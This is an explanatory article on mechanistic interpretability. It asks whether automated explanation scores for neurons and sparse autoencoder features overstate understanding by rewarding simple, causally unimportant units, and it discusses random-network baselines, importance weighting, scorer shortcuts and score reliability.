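# Do interpretability metrics reward explaining the easy, unimportant parts of a network?

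## What does it mean to explain part of a network, and what is the complaint?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out how the network produces its outputs. Developers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings, rather than writing the network's computations by hand, so they often cannot explain why the network works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

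A large network has far too many parts for people to describe each one and test the description by hand, so language models now do much of this work. Each part gets a short description and a score for how good the description is. Researchers average these scores, or count the parts with high ones, to compare methods or to judge how much of a network they understand. Critics suspect that the averages and counts overstate this understanding, because the parts that get good descriptions may be the easy ones to explain and may contribute little to the network's behavior.

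### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39.

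A network has layers of *neurons* between its input and output. Each neuron multiplies incoming numbers by learned weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The resulting number is the neuron's *activation* on that token. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found a neuron that is active on French text and almost nothing else, apart from the occasional French name in a text in another language. "French text" is a short explanation of that neuron.

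Many neurons have no such description. One neuron in a small language model, an example from Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual account of such mixtures is that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, and so spreads each property over several of them. Researchers therefore look for the patterns across neurons. Their main tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second, small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary:

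$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at one place in the model, $b$ is a constant, each $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $f_j(x)$ is how much of that direction $x$ contains. On any given token, nearly all the $f_j(x)$ are zero. Each dictionary entry is an *SAE feature* (many papers call it a latent), and $f_j(x)$ is its activation. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in its Sonnet model that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and on images of the bridge. A *unit* is any single part of a network that gets its own explanation, whether a neuron or an SAE feature.

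### Two separate numbers for each unit

An *explanation score* measures how well a verbal description of a unit predicts when the unit is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which a language model writes the description and a scorer tests whether it predicts the unit's activation in new contexts. For the French neuron, "French text" should score well and "text about cheese" should not. Scoring methods differ mainly in what the scorer has to predict. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) identifies simulation and detection as the two dominant methods. In simulation, the scorer estimates the activation token by token. In detection, it picks out the passages where the unit is active.

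*Causal importance* is measured with a different experiment, called *ablation*. A researcher replaces a unit's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, runs the model again, and records how much the output or the loss changes. Gurnee and colleagues fixed the French neuron at zero on every token. In a model with 70 million parameters (the settings that training adjusts), the loss on French text rose by 8% on average, while the loss on other text barely changed. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

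A unit's causal importance depends on the inputs used to measure it. If one text in a hundred were French, the 8% effect would shrink to about 0.08% over the whole collection. Importance also depends on the kind of ablation, since replacing a unit's activation with zero can give a different result from replacing it with an average. The description "French text" is equally short for both models, although the effect is forty times smaller in the large one, so how simple a unit is doesn't determine how much it matters.

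The scoring procedure doesn't use the ablation result. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which introduced this kind of scoring for language models in 2023, acknowledges this gap with an example. A neuron active on full stops might make the next word more likely to be capitalized, or add one to a running count of sentences. The explanation "active on full stops" would get the same score in either case, and even if no later part of the network used the neuron.

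### Three claims inside one complaint

Leavitt and Morcos raised the worry before explanation scores existed. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they objected that researchers often assume, without verifying it, that some property of a single neuron affects the network's behaviour. Three years later, OpenAI scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI remarked that most of these "are not very interesting". This suggests that high scores may favour unimportant neurons, but a neuron that researchers find uninteresting can still be necessary for the network's behaviour.

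In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, whose weights were random. In many settings, the explanation scores were close to those for trained models. A high average score therefore does not guarantee that an SAE has found features the network learned and computes with.

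The complaint in its full form combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Simple units score higher. A feature that is active on one particular token, whatever surrounds it, is easy to describe and easy to predict. Testing this means comparing scores across units of differing simplicity, which Heap and colleagues gauge by how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens.
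2. Simple units matter less to the network. Only ablation, or some other intervention on the model, can test this.
3. Averages and counts treat all units alike, so high scores on simple, unimportant units inflate the total. This is partly a claim about how researchers report results and partly a matter of arithmetic.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports its interpretability score as the mean over 100 features, drawn uniformly at random from those that pass an activation filter. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) averages over 100 randomly sampled neurons and reports 0.866 for a network built to be interpretable and 0.565 for a conventional dense one. Guessing would score 0.5. The mean over neurons gives the same weight to neurons the network depends on and neurons that could be removed without changing its output.

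Uniform sampling can also miss the most important units if importance is concentrated. Suppose one unit in a thousand belongs to a small group that accounts for most of the network's performance. A uniform sample of 100 units would miss all of them about nine times in ten.

Even if simple units score higher and matter less, it does not follow that high-scoring units matter less. If simplicity has a correlation of +0.5 with score and −0.5 with importance, the correlation between score and importance can be anywhere from −1 to +0.5. It is guaranteed to be negative only if the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1. Some high-scoring units may not be simple, and those could be the ones that matter most. The relation between score and importance therefore needs to be measured directly.

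### When a plain average overstates understanding

Take $n$ units. Unit $i$ has explanation score $s_i$ and causal importance $m_i$. No importance is negative, and at least one is above zero. (Ablation sometimes lowers the loss, in which case the researcher has to count that unit as zero or use the size of the change.) The plain mean of the scores is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$$

and the *importance-weighted score*, in which each unit counts in proportion to its causal importance, is

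$$\bar{s}_m = \frac{\sum_i m_i s_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

The covariance of importance and score is the average product of their deviations from their means, which multiplies out to

$$\mathrm{Cov}(m,s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i-\bar{m})(s_i-\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i m_i s_i - \bar{m}\,\bar{s}.$$

Divide both sides by the mean importance $\bar{m}$. Since $\sum_i m_i = n\bar{m}$, the first term on the right becomes the weighted mean, and the second becomes the plain mean:

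$$\bar{s}_m - \bar{s} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m,s)}{\bar{m}}.$$

The plain mean is higher than the weighted mean exactly when the covariance between score and importance is negative, meaning that units with higher scores tend to be less important. If the covariance is zero, the two means are equal, however much the units differ in importance. If it is positive, the plain mean is lower than the weighted mean.

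An invented network of ten units shows the size the effect can reach:

| Units | Score of each | Importance of each | Share of units | Share of total importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 16 | 20% | 80% |

The plain mean is $(8 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 0.3)/10 = 0.78$. The weighted mean is $(8 \times 0.9 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.3 \times 16)/40 = 16.8/40 = 0.42$. The average of the products $m_i s_i$ is 1.68 and the product of the averages is $4 \times 0.78 = 3.12$, so the covariance is −1.44. Dividing the covariance by the mean importance of 4 gives −0.36, which equals the weighted mean minus the plain mean.

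The same identity holds for counts. If each unit gets the value 1 when its score reaches some threshold and 0 when it does not, the plain mean is *coverage*, which here means the share of units that a researcher would call explained. With a threshold of 0.8, coverage in the invented network is 80%, but the explained units hold only 20% of the importance.

The covariance is also the correlation $r$ multiplied by the two standard deviations, so the gap between the means equals

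$$r\,\sigma_s\,\frac{\sigma_m}{\bar{m}}.$$

The general result is old. Yule (1927) gave it in this form in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* and applied it to poor relief in England and Wales. In 1891 the plain mean of the district rates was 3.29% of the population, but the national rate was 2.69%, because populous districts tended to have lower rates. The correlation between population and rate, calculated from Yule's figures, was only about −0.39, but it raised the plain mean more than a fifth above the national rate because the districts varied so much in size that the standard deviation of their populations was larger than the average population.

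The same could happen in a network where a few units carry most of the importance. If the standard deviation of scores is 0.24, as in the invented example, and the standard deviation of importance is ten times its mean, a correlation of −0.1 between score and importance puts the plain mean 0.24 above the weighted mean, even though that correlation would look negligible on a scatter plot.

The weighted mean depends only on each unit's importance relative to the average, because multiplying every $m_i$ by the same constant doesn't change the mean. The French neuron's effect on the loss was forty times smaller in the larger model, but that model has roughly 44 times as many neurons (about 524,000, against about 12,000 in the small one). The neuron may therefore be no less important relative to the other neurons in its model.

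Leavitt and Morcos ask interpretability researchers to state what result would prove their hypotheses wrong, and the identity provides such a result here. The test is to measure score and importance for the same units, specifying the ablation and the set of inputs. A correlation of zero or above would refute the charge that the plain average overstates understanding of that network, even if simple units scored higher.

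A metric can also fail by ignoring importance, even when importance is uncorrelated with how well units are explained. If the two importances of 16 in the invented network are moved from the badly explained units to two of the well-explained ones, the weighted mean rises from 0.42 to 0.87. The plain mean stays at 0.78, as it would however the importances were rearranged. If the plain mean matches the weighted mean in one network, that is luck, and the two can differ in the next.

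The omission also affects what researchers have reason to work on. In the original version of the example, raising the description score of one unimportant unit from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.01 to the plain mean, and so does raising that of one important unit from 0.3 to 0.4. The weighted mean rises by 0.0025 for the unimportant unit and by 0.04, sixteen times as much, for the important one. A team trying to raise the plain mean has no reason to prefer the important unit, and if that unit is harder to describe, the team has a reason to leave it alone.

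## How are explanations scored, and can trivial features score well?

Whether simple units score higher depends on the scorer's task. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source version of OpenAI's 2023 pipeline, which several later studies reuse.

### From activating text to a score

Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and recorded when each SAE feature was active. In an SAE with 131,000 features, 15% were never active on this text, so these features could not be scored.

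For each remaining feature, they gave another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature was active. Marks showed the active tokens, and a list under each passage gave the size of each activation. The model then wrote one short description of the pattern. (Whether the passages should show the feature at its strongest or over its whole range is a separate problem.)

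The last step is scoring. Besides simulation and detection, there is a third common method, called fuzzing.

In *simulation*, OpenAI's original method, the score is the correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_t$ over all tokens of some new passages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

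Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the neuron's activity score about 0. Random text alone is a poor test because it rarely activates a given neuron, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*. OpenAI therefore mixed random passages with the ones that activate the neuron most strongly.

In *detection*, Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that don't, and it accepted or rejected each one. If $h$ is the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts and $f$ the share of non-activating passages that it wrongly accepts, the score is

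$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(h + 1 - f),$$

and guessing gives 0.5.

In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The feature is active on the marked tokens in activating passages and inactive on them in the others.

Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheaper of two forms of simulation. They also proposed intervention scoring, which tests descriptions of how a feature affects the model's output rather than descriptions of when it is active.

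The scores give some information about how well a description fits its feature. When Paulo and colleagues assigned descriptions to features at random, the median score was 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing. The real descriptions had medians of 0.74 and 0.76 respectively. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted the text, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and about 0.6 with detection and simulation scores.

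But the three methods can give the same feature very different scores. A feature in Gemma that is active on linking verbs such as "is" got 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing. Its description identified the right kind of token, but such tokens are very common, and the description didn't specify which passages activate the feature. A feature for web addresses with query parameters got 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Telling a marked web address from other marked text is easy, but in simulation the scorer must predict which part of the address activates the feature.

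### One word and one broad idea

Heap and colleagues list a feature that activates on the word "papers". Its strongest examples are about abrasive papers, proofreading student papers and the papers a driver should carry, so the feature responds to the word regardless of its meaning.

If a feature's description is "the word 'papers'", the scorer only has to search for a string in all three tasks. In simulation, it predicts a high activation on "papers" and zero elsewhere. In fuzzing, it checks whether the marked token is "papers", and in detection it looks for the word anywhere in the passage. If "papers" makes up one token in 20,000 (an invented rate), about one in 600 random 32-token passages contains it. Then $h$ is 1, $f$ is below 0.002, and the accuracy is above 0.99.

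Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma for a broader idea, and its simulation score was 0.04. Its description mentions verbs, prepositions and adverbs of direction, movement or progression. In a passage about a bar with three months left to close, the feature was active on "to close down", but the scorer predicted activity on "waited" and on a different "to". The description did help to find the right passages. Ranking passages by their similarity to it scored 0.74, where chance is 0.5. But simulation requires predicting which words the feature is active on, and the description doesn't give enough information to do that.

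Broad ideas cause a different problem for detection because they are common in ordinary text. Suppose 30% of the non-activating passages also mention movement. A scorer that applies the description perfectly then has $f = 0.3$ and can't score above 0.85. To do better, the description would have to distinguish the passages about movement that activate the feature from those that don't, which may take more than one sentence.

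The single-word feature easily scores well because applying its description takes no judgment and almost no random passage fits it. Broader features can also score well. One description of a feature for meals and leftovers scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing.

Testing on random passages can also miss mistakes. In *Open source automated interpretability for sparse autoencoder features* (2024), the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the description is just "the word 'stop'", one token in 5,000 is "stop", and one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "won't". The description is then wrong about nine in ten occurrences of the word. But only about 0.6% of random passages contain it, so the detection score is still 0.997. Simulation has a similar weakness, because a scorer that predicts activity on every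 "stop" can still get a high correlation. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages can't show whether a feature is active on a word everywhere or only in a certain context.

A high-scoring feature with a trivial description may not be trivial, since the description may leave out context that the network had to compute. Stricter tests find such errors. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether neurons in GPT-2 XL were active on all the text that matched their descriptions and on no other text. It found high error rates even for the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident.

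### Networks that have learned nothing

If a feature can score well just by following a single word, a network with random weights should also yield features that score well, as long as it represents different words differently. Heap and colleagues tested this on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model, which differed in their weights and in their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for its input tokens.

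| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomized except embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Randomized throughout | Random, the same at every occurrence of a token | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | New random noise at every occurrence of a token | Trained |

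Every version of the network except the control receives "papers" as the same list of numbers each time the word appears. In the control, the list changes each time, so no feature can respond consistently to the word.

Heap and colleagues trained each SAE on 100 million tokens. They drew 100 features at random from each one and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them and score the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing. They report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the scorer is more confident about a correctly marked passage than about an incorrectly marked one. Random guessing would again score 0.5.

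In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection scores were also similar across the trained and randomized versions. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the pattern, and neither did using other dictionary sizes. In the model with 1 billion parameters, Heap and colleagues also made the dictionary 32 times smaller and let only 4 entries be active at a time instead of 32. The SAE then reconstructed the model's activations clearly worse, but its explanation scores stayed about the same.

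To find out how simple these features were, they calculated the *entropy* of each one. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, over the passages that the explainer saw, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

A feature that is active only on the token "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that is equally active on 20 different tokens has an entropy of $\log 20$, or about 3.

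In trained models, the entropy rose from early layers to late ones. In the randomized models, it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth. The "papers" feature comes from a step-0 model, and other features in models with random weights are active on "trainers", "tasks", "small" and "Fest".

Heap and colleagues also plotted entropy against score for individual features of the largest model. In each randomized version, the correlation was negative, so descriptions tended to score lower for features that were active on more tokens. This directly supports the claim that simple units score higher. But the correlation was weaker in the trained version, which is the kind of network researchers want to explain, and some features there had both high entropy and a high score.

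Entropy is only a rough measure of simplicity. One feature from the trained model is most active on "Development" in phrases such as "Economic Development Authority". Its entropy is probably low, but the feature's activation may well depend on the previous word. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good description. In a randomized model, one feature's top examples were "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark", but the explainer described it as active on nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

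Explanation scores do sometimes differ between trained and random networks. Anthropic found in 2023 that they separate a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a similar difference in their smallest model, where the randomized versions scored relatively low. The gap narrowed as the models grew. They guess that this is because larger SAEs have more specific features, which are easier to score. That is plausible, since the largest SAEs had about 260,000 features for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, enough to give every token its own. But the scores hardly changed in the experiment with the much smaller dictionary, which counts against their guess.

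Chess is another exception. Karvonen and others, cited by Heap and colleagues, found that SAEs extract far more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its units already carry meaning and each is rare. A word like "serendipitous" appears rarely and means much the same thing each time. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't tied to any one symbol in the game record, so a network has to compute it.

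A defender of SAEs could also say that they describe the random network correctly. Suppose an input $x$ is a sum of a few directions plus noise, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon.$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but the list $z$ of what is present stays the same. An SAE that finds a direction for "papers" in a random network has found something real, which the network passed along from its input. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility, but they also found signs in toy experiments that random networks make their input sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

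This is a good defense of SAEs, but it also supports the criticism of the scores, because if it is right, a network can get a high average just by passing its input along.

### SAEs with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomized the model and trained the SAE as usual. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used a trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and kept part of the SAE at or near its random starting values. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each dictionary entry is, and a decoder, which holds the entries' directions. In one baseline, the decoder stayed at its random starting values throughout training, and in another, the encoder did. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (an angle of at most about 37 degrees).

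GPT-4o-mini described 200 features sampled from each SAE. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini then sorted 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages for each feature. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen SAE can't have found the model's true features. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of its 73,728 random starting points lies within 37 degrees of a given direction is less than 1 in $10^{315}$. That calculation is right, but the constraint leaves more freedom than it suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start $r$ has the form

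$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. In so many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to $r$, so training can choose $u$ to match a feature of the model and give $d$ a similarity of about 0.6 with it. Besides, training can adjust the encoder freely. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and activity is all that the explanation score tests.

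The frozen encoder is therefore the harder test. Each of its features activates according to a random projection of the model's activations, with only the threshold learned. About 30% of these features still scored above 0.7. Some random projections of a trained model's activations are thus easy to describe, but most are not, so on this baseline the score does reflect the lack of learned projections.

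The two SAEs also scored similarly on causal editing, with 0.73 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.72 for the trained one. This test measures how well an edit changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts about Paris. But across all the baselines, models and layers that Korznikov and colleagues ran three times, the trained SAE was significantly better in 20 of 30 editing comparisons. They ran the explanation scores only once, so a difference of 0.02 is hard to interpret. They present the result as a criticism of current evaluation, not as a verdict on SAEs.

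Their other experiment tests which features an SAE finds. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some active thousands of times more often than others. Four kinds of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. If real SAEs behave the same way, rare features never get a description or a score, so the average score across an SAE's features cannot reflect them.

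### High scores without reading the description

A scorer might also judge test items correctly without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for patterns in the items that would make this possible. Chen used data from Neuronpedia, a public website with descriptions and scores for SAE features, and analyzed the results of 1,001 past fuzzing runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each activating example is a window of 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, which is on the middle token 91.3% of the time.

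Chen's rule classifies a window as activating whenever its middle token is marked. Its accuracy was 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models given the descriptions. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code. If the marks in the non-activating windows were on random tokens instead, the rule's accuracy would be 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically significant. A rule that uses only the number of marks avoids this uncertainty. Non-activating windows have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones have 1.9, and the counting rule's accuracy was 0.969.

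Simulation has a similar problem. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. For 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, predicting activity throughout those five passages and none elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227. GPT-4's simulations from the descriptions got 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this shortcut. The comparison shows how much correlation can come from knowing only which passages activate a neuron, not which tokens do.

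Chen doesn't ask whether simple features benefit most from the centered windows, but one of the formulas in the paper implies that they do. Take a predictor that outputs 1 on the middle token and 0 elsewhere. Its simulation score is

$$r = (\mu_c - \mu_o)\,\frac{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the feature's mean activation on middle tokens, $\mu_o$ its mean on all others, $\pi$ the share of tokens that are in the middle (here 1/17) and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of all activations. Neuronpedia's runs have 20 activating windows and 5 non-activating ones. If a feature has the same activation on the middle token of every activating window and is inactive everywhere else, as a single-word feature might be, the predictor scores 0.89. If the feature is equally active on five more tokens of each activating window, the score drops to 0.29. The average for the 500 features was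 0.73. A feature for one word can thus be predictable before anyone has described it.

There is little sign that language models exploit the centered windows. In the few items where the position of the mark pointed to the wrong answer, they usually answered correctly. Chen also built new windows with the strongest activation at a random position and tested a commercial model, Jev, on 49 features. Its simulation score averaged 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it clearly used the descriptions. On Neuronpedia's windows, it averaged 0.478 for the same features, but those windows are also shorter and include a larger share of activating text, which may explain part of the difference. The two sets of scores ranked the features similarly (rank correlation 0.73), and Chen's test did not show that the shortcut had changed the order.

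The finding is therefore about how high the scores are. An accuracy of 0.84 looks impressive next to 0.5 but not next to 0.97. Chen recommends publishing, beside every explanation score, the best score that a rule can get without the description.

Features can also be scored without descriptions. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) argue that the usual scores confuse the quality of the explainer with the interpretability of the feature. In their main alternative, intruder detection, a person or a language model sees several passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. A faster variant uses a small model to measure whether activating passages resemble one another. In intruder detection, people's results correlated with language models' results at 0.84. The language models' results also correlated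 with fuzzing scores at 0.74, so intruder detection and fuzzing agree about many features.

Removing the description solves the problem of bad explainers, such as the one that misread "Stark", but it probably doesn't remove the advantage of simple features. If several passages have "papers" highlighted and the last has a different word highlighted, the odd one out is easy to spot.

### How much of a score belongs to the feature?

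These comparisons all use averages. Testing whether high-scoring units matter less requires scores for individual units, which are much less dependable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much the same feature's score changes when only the procedure changes. The study covered about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It varied the collection of texts, the random draw of activating passages, the model that writes the description and the wording of the description.

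The measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score and about 0 if the scores are pure noise. (Estimates can fall slightly below 0.) The usual convention is to call anything below 0.5 poor. For Pythia-160M, the results were:

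| Change in the procedure | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Different collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Different explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Reworded description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Drawing a new random sample from the same texts almost completely reorders the features by simulation score. The draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores in this model, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. For both simulation and detection, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Some of the change between collections of text may be legitimate, since a feature for program code should behave differently on Wikipedia, but that doesn't explain changes between two draws from the same collection.

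Average scores were steadier than individual ones. Across the four collections of text, mean detection for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69, and mean simulation between 0.57 and 0.71. Heap and colleagues' comparison uses averages over 100 features, so the instability of individual scores is no reason to dismiss it.

Noise in the scores matters for anyone who correlates them with causal importance. If the noise is unrelated to importance, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability. For detection scores from a single draw, that factor is $\sqrt{0.18}$, or about 0.42, so a true correlation of −0.5 would show up as about −0.21. Simulation scores from a single draw might show no correlation at all. A weak correlation between score and importance is therefore poor evidence that the two are unrelated, unless the researcher has averaged each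 feature's score over many draws.

The gap between the plain mean and the importance-weighted mean is less affected by noise. It depends on the covariance of score and importance, which noise unrelated to importance doesn't change on average. Such noise makes the estimate of the gap less precise but doesn't pull it toward zero.

### Why a random network can't settle importance

These experiments support the claim that simple units can easily score well, and show that a high score doesn't prove that a network learned to compute anything. They don't show that high-scoring features are unimportant, because none compares a feature's score with the effect of ablating it.

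Random networks are a bad place to look for that effect. One feature in a fully randomized Pythia model is active on the token "Pul", as in "Pulitzer" and "Pulverizer". The model predicts very poorly with or without the SAE, so the feature can't be helping it predict anything. In a trained model, "Pul" is a strong hint that "itzer" may come next, so a feature that carries the token's identity to later layers could reduce the loss a good deal. Both features could have the same short description and the same high score.

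## Do explanations describe only a unit's strongest activations?

An explanation can cover only a small part of what a unit does, even if the unit is very important to the network. Most pipelines start from the inputs that activate a unit most, because patterns are easiest to see there. OpenAI's 2023 pipeline gave GPT-4 the five text excerpts that most activated each neuron. For image models, MILAN writes a description from the top 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect chooses a description using the top 100.

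Scoring often has the same bias. OpenAI's simulation test uses the passages that activate a unit most strongly plus some random passages, which rarely include activations of intermediate strength. If strong activations are easy to describe but most of the unit's effect comes from weaker ones, the score reflects the easy part of the unit.

This is the original complaint applied to one unit's inputs instead of a network's units. Weighting scores by importance would not correct it, because an important unit's score would count for more but would still come from a few of that unit's inputs.

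A unit's top examples also depend on the dataset they come from. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes a 2021 finding about BERT, an early language model. Individual neurons seemed to encode a clear concept within one dataset but an unrelated one in another.

### How much of the effect comes from the top inputs?

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Its units are *channels*, each of which applies the same filter at every position in the image. Oikarinen and Weng set one channel at a time to zero and ran the network on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. They define the *impact* of unit $k$ on an image $x$ with correct label $y$ as

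$$I_k(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x,y) - \Delta L_k(x,y)\big).$$

For $\Delta\mathrm{Acc}_k$, an image scores 1 if only the intact network classifies it correctly, −1 if only the ablated network does, and 0 otherwise. This score is divided by the number of images the intact network classifies correctly. $\Delta L_k$ is the intact network's loss on the image minus the ablated network's loss, divided by the intact network's total loss over all images. A positive impact means the unit helps.

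They then rank the images from highest to lowest activation. *Top Impact* is the share of the unit's total impact, ignoring signs, that falls on the top fraction $\beta$ of the $N$ images:

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i \le \beta N} |I_k(x_{(i)},y_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i \le N} |I_k(x_{(i)},y_{(i)})|}.$$

If the unit had the same impact on every image, $TI_k(\beta)$ would equal $\beta$. The averages over units were:

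| Images included | First layer | Last block of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| Top 2% | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

Each of the top 15 images matters about nine times as much as an average image, but 15 images are too few to account for much of a unit's total effect. The shares are close to what we would expect if a unit's effect were proportional to its activation. If activations followed an exponential distribution, the top fraction $\beta$ would hold $\beta(1-\ln\beta)$ of the total activation, which gives 0.27%, 1.4%, 9.8% and 33% for the first four rows.

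A description can be complete despite a low Top Impact if the unit's weaker activations follow the same pattern as its strong ones. For example, a description written from 15 pictures of birds may also fit thousands of other pictures that activate the unit less.

Oikarinen and Weng give one example of each kind from the last block of ResNet-50. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout its range, with different types of bird at different strengths. Neuron 136 is most active on snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the images that activate a neuron most miss this response to animals.

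### Explaining a unit as a weighted sum

Their remedy is to describe each unit as a weighted sum of concepts. The predicted activation on image $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x),$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ appears in the image and $w_i$ is its weight. The formula for neuron 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled.

The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. Candidate concepts come from a regression on images from the whole range of activation. A search then adds them to the formula one by one, up to ten, and stops when another concept would raise the correlation with the true activations by 0.02 or less. Formulas for ResNet-50 average between four and five concepts.

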